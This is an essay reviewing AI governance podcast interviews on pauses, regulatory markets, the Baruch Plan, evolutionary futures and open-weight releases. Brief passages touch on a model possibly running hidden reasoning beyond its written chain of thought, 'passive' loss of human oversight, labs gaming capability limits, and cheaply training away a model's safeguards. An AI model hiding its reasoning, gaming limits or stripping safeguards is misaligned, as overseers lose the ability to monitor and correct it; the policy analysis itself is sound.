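Garfinkel thought that almost no important topic in AI governance had enough people working on it. He was fairly confident that fewer than ten people in the world knew both how American legislation works in practice and how AGI might cause a catastrophe.

Garfinkel wanted to know whether any existing law would let the US government stop a large training run on safety grounds. He had asked many people, who often had no answer. A GovAI fellow with a background in philosophy had been studying the question for two months, and Garfinkel thought this person probably understood it better than anyone else. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 later used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, which is a much weaker power than being able to stop them. President Trump revoked the order in January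 2025.

Garfinkel also asked, but did not answer, whether it would be good to make it harder for large AI companies to buy small ones. Fewer mergers might slow progress by spreading compute among more companies, or speed it up by preserving more approaches and competition. Slower American progress might give researchers time, but it might also shrink a lead that would let the United States pause later. Having more independent developers also raises the chance that one of them will be reckless. He also mentioned export controls and the regulation of large training runs as broad subjects that newcomers wrongly assumed others had covered.

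### Assadi's evolutionary future

Assadi took the argument about farming much further into the future. In his paper, he defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Garfinkel supervised the research, so their agreement about farming should not count as two independent opinions.

In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explained that the definition depends on whether people chose the future beforehand, not on whether that future is bad. Those who end up living in it may well like it, because competition can change what people want as well as what they do.

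Assadi's main example is a world in which digital minds do most of the work. Their owners, or the minds themselves, could copy and edit them quickly, and the most productive versions would spread. Over many generations, they might lose interests that did not help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose conscious experience. Space settlement could have a similar effect. The first settlers to reach a region might keep it, so groups that used all their resources to copy themselves and move on would gradually claim more space than groups with other interests.

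Moorhouse objected that the last two centuries do not look like this. Most people live well above subsistence, and countries can afford policies that may hurt them economically, such as strict limits on nuclear power. Assadi replied with an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dreamtime" because economic growth has temporarily outrun population growth. Technology can't improve for ever if there is a best way to do most things under the laws of physics. If population keeps growing after that, incomes will fall back towards subsistence. The weak step is the assumption that population will keep growing, since people may go on choosing small families, and Assadi said that the question was still open. Digital minds would strengthen his case because they are so easy to copy.

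His paper considers three possible solutions. One is a *world government*, formed by voluntary union or conquest, which could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. The main objection is that neither route looks safe or likely. Voluntary union would require rivals to trust one another even more than an ordinary treaty does, and conquest would probably mean war between nuclear powers. A world government could also make a bad choice permanent.

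Under *strong multilateral coordination*, states would stay independent but jointly hold back. Assadi recommended James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which describes two of the obstacles. Each side has private information that it may gain by hiding or misrepresenting, and neither can be sure that the other will keep a promise once breaking it becomes advantageous. He suggested that lie detection might help with coordination, and that AGI systems with stable goals might enforce rules, but each state would then have to trust whoever built those systems.

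With a *strong defensive advantage*, communities could ignore their competitors because nobody could conquer them. This is attractive because it needs no agreement, but it depends on facts about weapons that governments can't do much to change. It also protects only what a community already holds, so more competitive groups could still take everything that nobody had claimed.

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these three, its probability must be at least:

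P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of these has a 50% chance, the result is 12.5%. For the result to fall below 1% with equal odds at each stage, every escape would need a chance of at least 78%. The real figure may be higher than these examples suggest, because the distrust that prevents a world government would probably prevent strong coordination too. On the other hand, competition might lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway, and then the product would no longer be a lower bound. Assadi argues convincingly that people need very confident beliefs about the far future to dismiss the possibility, but he does not defend a particular number.

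He is much less sure that anyone should act on it. He acknowledges in his paper that attempts to stop competition from eroding human values may fail or create serious risks of their own.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Rivals have tried to prevent an arms race before it started. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give them up first, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

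Robichaud, who said this was outside his expertise, called the plan "probably a doomed effort" in Hear This Idea's *Carl Robichaud on Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*. The Soviets never believed the United States would hand over its weapons, nor did the Americans believe the Soviets would refrain from building any. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured them, but the United Nations was new and had little capacity. Soviet spies were already at work, and everyone now knew a bomb was possible.

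Yet Robichaud did not think this kind of failure was inevitable for every technology. He wondered what would have happened if scientists had developed the bomb in an age of satellite images and better monitoring. Inspectors would have had few facilities to watch, since there was no civilian nuclear power. He also concluded that, in general, it is much easier to refrain from something than to stop after investing money and political capital in it.

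For AI, these two lessons conflict. An early agreement has fewer interests to overcome, but early on there may be no good way to check compliance and little proof of danger. By 1946 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do, but Robichaud called AI "trickier" because people disagreed about how large its risks were, how soon they would come and whether they existed at all. AI also has far more civilian uses than atomic energy had then. Inspectors could count large groups of chips, but they would not know from the count what a developer had trained on them.

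### The Manchester Compact and other agreements

Robichaud was the most hopeful of the three about binding rivals to an agreement, because he thought better monitoring might have made the 1946 agreement more feasible. Garfinkel put more weight on enforcement, and his argument here is stronger. If American inspectors had found a secret Soviet bomb programme, the United States would still have had to decide how to respond. Monitoring can give other countries time to respond to a breach, but they also need a response that is less dangerous than the breach. Assadi left open whether future technology could solve the problems of both monitoring and enforcement.

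Governments have so far agreed mostly on things that require them to give up little. The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The 30 countries that attended also commissioned an International AI Safety Report, according to the House of Lords Library. The 2025 edition describes the danger of a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI systems properly. This is close to Assadi's concern because it could happen without anyone choosing it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country has much to gain from breaking that agreement, so it resembles the air traffic codes more than the Baruch Plan. Even symbolic agreement was difficult by February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris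 AI summit.

Britain is now trying again. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four parts:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
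- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The announcement includes no penalty for a country that ignores the compact.

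By Garfinkel's reasoning, the first part should be the easiest to agree on, because every government wants AI it can control. Its weakness is technical. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute has said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. More than three years after Garfinkel's interview, the methods that developers were supposed to adopt out of self-interest are still not ready. Reporting and outside checks are harder to agree on, because a company or country that discloses its problems may help its rivals.

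The G20 at least includes both of the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Without them, the compact would mostly bind countries that are not in the AI race.

Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Garfinkel's distinction between companies and states suggests the opposite order, because Parliament can compel companies in Britain to report incidents and accept inspections, whereas Burnham can only ask other governments to do the same.

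## Proposals for governments and laboratories: Gillian Hadfield, Michael Aird, Katja Grace and Elizabeth Seger

Legislatures that can compel AI companies still have to decide what to require of them, and most can't write rules as fast as the technology changes. Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed that governments set the aims and let private firms work out the rules.

### Regulatory markets

In Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, AI was one part of a wider discussion of why societies need law, which also took in the decentralised, collective punishments of ancient Athens. The market idea is older than the interview too. Hadfield had argued, in a journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that people and organisations should be able to choose their rules from competing private providers. Hadfield and Jack Clark, who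 then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, adapted the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Hadfield was also advising OpenAI. In their written version, the scheme has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve those outcomes.
3. Every company in the market must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but can choose which.
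4. The government checks the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

The argument for private regulators is that they can revise technical rules without waiting for a new law, and can pay enough to hire people who understand the systems. Governments struggle to hire such people because, as Aird pointed out in his interview, they can earn a great deal in industry. Elected politicians would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

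The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Hadfield's safeguard is a "superregulator" that licenses the regulators and can revoke their licences. That should work for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. If a strict regulator leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and a lenient one leaves 1%, the lenient one still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, against 99% for the strict one. The government would have to judge them by their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it wanted the regulators to supply. Critics still raise the problem, and Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discussed both the "race to the bottom" and the limits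 of soft law in dealing with catastrophic risks.

Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, of the organisation Fathom, explained a Californian version, the bill SB 813, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. Public bodies would set safety outcomes, and competing certifiers would write and enforce the detailed standards. Compliance would be voluntary, and companies that complied would get protection from liability. Leniency would therefore matter more, since a lax certifier would be selling legal protection along with its approval.

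American states have mostly passed simpler laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like Hadfield's scheme, it relies on private outsiders, but auditors normally check a company against rules that someone else wrote, whereas Hadfield's regulators would write the rules and be accountable for the results.

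A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is further from her idea. Under the draft that Politico published in October 2026, evaluators would need no licence, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill therefore lacks Hadfield's main protection against lenient evaluators, which is that the government can withdraw their licences. The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

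### Aird's three layers

Hadfield offered one design, but Aird, in Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, was more interested in how to choose between designs. He described a tiny field with no agreed plan. By the rough estimates he used, about 100 people worked on AI governance because of existential risk and another 300 on technical safety. He had been a school mathematics teacher until about three years before and now helped to lead a team that he thought was around a tenth of the governance field, a situation he called "not good".

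He used three terms to organize the choices. A *threat model* is an account of how things could go badly wrong. A *theory of victory* is a high-level plan for how humanity could come through safely. An *intermediate goal* is a more specific change that would help, but it is still too broad to assign to someone as a week's work.

His chip-monitoring example shows how these fit together. The threat is that companies rush out an unsafe system because they want the profits and don't understand the danger. One theory of victory is an international regime that limits risky training and checks that everyone complies. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and how people are using them, so a suitable intermediate goal is hardware that makes such checks possible. The concrete tasks are then to work out which chipmakers and agencies to approach and what to ask them for.

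The exercise is most useful when one goal serves several plans. Hardware monitoring would also help if the United States and its allies enforced limits on their own, so someone undecided between the two plans can still support it. The American export controls of October 2022 are harder to judge. Aird thought they probably helped the American-led plan by keeping more capability in the West, but they increased tension with China and so may have hurt the international one. His other theories of victory relied on cooperation among the leading laboratories, on one laboratory using a safe and only moderately powerful system to reduce the danger, or on muddling through with many overlapping safeguards. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues have since compared similar plans in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, and they include war and the concentration of power among the threats.

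Aird thought a treaty was less likely to succeed than cooperation among laboratories, but he wanted some people to start working on treaties immediately. Companies can change their practices quickly in an emergency, while governments need years to negotiate.

He also worried that well-meaning people might do harm by locking in a bad policy, making AI risk a partisan issue, or exciting powerful people about a technology they had ignored. When many people can each take an irreversible step alone, the most mistaken of them decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful step as a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 65%. Aird advised talking first to others who could take the same step, including some who tend to worry.

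### The survey of intermediate goals

Aird's team at Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people in the field in October and November 2022, and 107 responded. Respondents rated 53 goals from −3 to 3 by how they would feel if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on each for at least five years.

Respondents' favourites included securing and monitoring very large groups of AI chips around the world, and American or British spending on security features in the chips. They also wanted staff at leading laboratories to take the risks more seriously, better coordination among those laboratories, and a lower chance of war between great powers. When the team asked for suggestions, respondents proposed outside audits and slower progress in AI capabilities. Respondents disliked the idea of more government spending on general AI research and development.

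People agreed less on how good each goal was. Aird said the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, roughly the distance between "a little excited" and "moderately excited". People were only moderately sure of their answers, and many expected that more research could change them.

These results are better evidence of what one community thought than of what works. Rethink Priorities picked people who knew about "longtermist" AI governance, which gives great weight to the far future, and Open Philanthropy was one of the main funders of such work. The question also assumed a careful funder, so a respondent could rate a goal highly and still dread other people pursuing it. An Open Philanthropy essay, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, had already acknowledged the difficulty of knowing which intermediate goals would clearly help.

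In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices for laboratories. A majority supported each of the practices but one, and support for third-party audits was especially strong.

### Grace's doubts about the case for alarm

Aird put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at around 25%, mostly out of deference to other people. Grace had spent years trying to find out whether the arguments behind such numbers were any good. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she summarised the basic case in three steps, and she had objections to each: very capable AI will have goals, those goals will probably be bad, and capable agents with bad goals will probably bring disaster.

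An AI system can be useful without pursuing a goal at all costs. Employers want staff who know their role and leave the rest of the company alone, and they may want the same from AI. Modern systems also learn from examples, whereas older arguments about AI having bad goals assumed that people would have to write human values down and would leave out something vital. Image generators, for example, include the nose when they produce a face, even though nobody could describe a face in words well enough for someone to draw it.

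Grace was also unsure that a superhuman system could overpower everyone. What matters is how much thinking goes towards each set of aims, and people would have AI tools of their own. Corporations already outthink any individual and do not share human values exactly, but they have not destroyed humanity. (She added that perhaps they are just slow.)

The hosts pointed out that a system can understand people's values without sharing those values. Grace called this a real problem, but noted that language models reason better when they write out their reasoning, and took this as a sign that they could not easily run a separate, hidden train of thought. This is the part of her argument that depended most on the models of 2023. It holds only if the written reasoning is a fairly full account of what drives the system and later systems still need to write their reasoning down.

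She was still worried. Her last calculation had put the chance of the world being destroyed at 19%, and she thought her estimate might have risen since, partly because of how people had behaved during the pandemic.

### The case for slowing down

People who fear that someone will build a ruinous AI system can try to build a safer one first or try to stop anyone from building the ruinous one. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought the second response at least deserved consideration. On the podcast, she reasoned that if something might kill you, it is good to have more time. Safety researchers could use that time, and people would see more problems in weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. Gradual progress also makes it less likely that one company or system suddenly gains power over everyone else.

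Grace questioned the usual objection to slowing AI development, which is that rivals will not wait. She doubted that AI development is really an arms race, because the winner of an ordinary arms race survives. If winning may kill everyone, it can make sense to go slowly even while a rival rushes, since the extra time may make the rival's system safer too.

An invented example shows when she is right. Suppose a developer values its own victory at 1, a rival's at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If it goes slowly, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe is 20%. Racing raises those figures to 30% and 50%.

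Slow: 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.54

Race: 0.7 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.525

Going slowly scores slightly higher, but if the developer thinks a rival's victory is worth nothing, racing scores 0.35 and going slowly 0.18. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for companies that could tolerate each other's success and weakest for governments that fear conquest. It also fails if the developer thinks racing adds little risk.

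Grace suggested that the United States might slow down a great deal without asking China for anything in return. Giving up an apparent advantage would show that Americans believed the danger was real, and China might begin to worry too. She called this a "wild proposal" that deserved study.

Grace looked to biology for precedents. In the 1970s some researchers were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, until others realised that a strain that spread between people could be a global disaster. Scientists agreed to a moratorium, although many of them opposed it. Scientists at the Asilomar conference then sorted experiments by danger, set safety rules for each class and banned the most dangerous. Grace also mentioned medicine, where regulators hold back valuable treatments over concerns that can seem minor. She agreed with Moorhouse that few people develop new recreational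 drugs, although many could.

Righetti asked whether societies had ever slowed something that was actually dangerous, and Grace admitted that she did not know how dangerous the Asilomar experiments had been. Her examples show that people can delay a valuable technology, but not that they delay the dangerous ones. Asilomar also involved a small profession at an early stage. Grace thought restraint was easier before particular people stood to make "piles of money" the following year, and AI companies are well past that point. Garfinkel's warning that bans only postpone things is a weaker objection here, because Grace wanted postponement.

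Grace signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, which the leading laboratories did not carry out. She reasoned that once the letter existed, the only choice was whether to give it more support, and that even a failed attempt would help the next one if it got attention. Moorhouse wondered whether a false alarm would use up public trust. Grace saw it more as a bet, which advocates would win if AI continued to look frightening.

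### Objections to a pause

Grace took seriously the objection that a pause in training may not slow progress in compute and algorithms. If both kept improving at Epoch's rates through a six-month pause, developers could resume with the equivalent of more than three times the compute, and AI capabilities would make a larger jump with less warning. A pause that also covered chip purchases would avoid some of this, but governments would have to enforce it through the chip supply.

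Careful developers may also lose their lead if they pause, and that lead is now short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If only American companies had stopped for six months, Chinese developers would have caught up after about three months at their existing pace. Their progress might have slowed, though, since developers who follow often learn from the leaders' models. Grace answered this concern in 2023 by arguing that a leader on the verge of very powerful AI would be unlikely to stop for as long as six months, so its lead was worth less than people hoped.

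Delay also harms people. Grace mentioned critics of slow drug approval, who complain that patients go without treatment, and slower AI could also mean later medicines. How much this matters depends on the size of the risk. At Grace's 19%, a delay of a few months seems worthwhile if it lowers the risk noticeably, while someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand would see little reason to wait.

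The laboratories have moved away from committing to pause on their own. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. The organisers of a public statement against the company cited that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026)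 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Kaplan's second complaint is more serious for an agreement among rivals, because each would gain by appearing to be under the limit. Shared limits would at least spare a careful company from stopping while its competitors carried on. Aird had also foreseen a legal obstacle. Companies that agree not to race might be breaking competition law, so governments may have to give them permission.

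### When to release a model's weights

A limit on the leading laboratories does little about models that are already public. Seger had studied that problem at GovAI before moving to the think tank Demos, and she began the Hear This Idea episode *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* by distinguishing terms that people often confuse. Software is open source if anyone can download the source code under a licence that lets them use, change and build on it, without discrimination against particular people or uses. An AI model has more parts, and its developer can release some or all of the weights, training data, documentation and several kinds of code. Meta's Llama models were downloadable, but Seger did not count them as open source because of their licence. The more exact term for a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify is *open-weight model*.

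Seger relied on an early draft of the Open Source Initiative's definition, and Moorhouse and Righetti told listeners that a later draft was much clearer about the different components. The change makes little difference to her argument, because a person who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and will ignore the licence.

Seger thought releasing a model did more good than harm in the vast majority of cases. Outside developers find flaws, and they have been especially good at fitting the abilities of large models into small ones. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights. Companies also benefit, because engineers learn to use their tools and customers may buy related products. Righetti added that if only companies and a few regulators can test a model, everybody else has to take their word for how dangerous it is.

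The drawbacks come from losing control of the model. Righetti mentioned an estimate that someone had trained away a model's safeguards for about $200. A flaw in a popular model can spread to every product built on it, and the developer cannot force people to install a correction. Some will not want to, because safety updates often make a model less capable. Seger thought people exaggerated how irreversible a release is, since sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down and most people will then struggle to find it. Removal helps against casual misuse, but a determined group will already have a copy.

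Seger thought the harms of releasing a model would outweigh the benefits if it gave a determined group serious help with something extreme, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or running a highly persuasive influence campaign. She thought no existing safeguard would make such a model safe to release. She did not say where this threshold lies. Most people she met at workshops accepted that it could exist but disagreed about where it was and how soon a model would reach it.

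Until then, she wanted developers to look for ways to keep the benefits of openness without publishing everything. They could let vetted researchers download a model, or offer researchers deeper access over the internet. Seger also warned against relying on secrecy, because models leak. Moorhouse pointed out that a leading model's weights would fit on a memory card. Seger therefore thought governments should restrict other steps toward a disaster, for example by controlling access to the machines that make DNA.

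Before Llama 3.1 came out, Seger expected the most advanced models to remain closed and open ones to follow after a lag, which is roughly what has happened. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

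Given this lag, governments may have roughly three to seven months after a closed model crosses Seger's threshold before anyone can download something similar. American rules on releasing weights would not bind the Chinese developer of the leading open model, so governments would need to have defences such as controls on DNA synthesis in place before the closed model appears.
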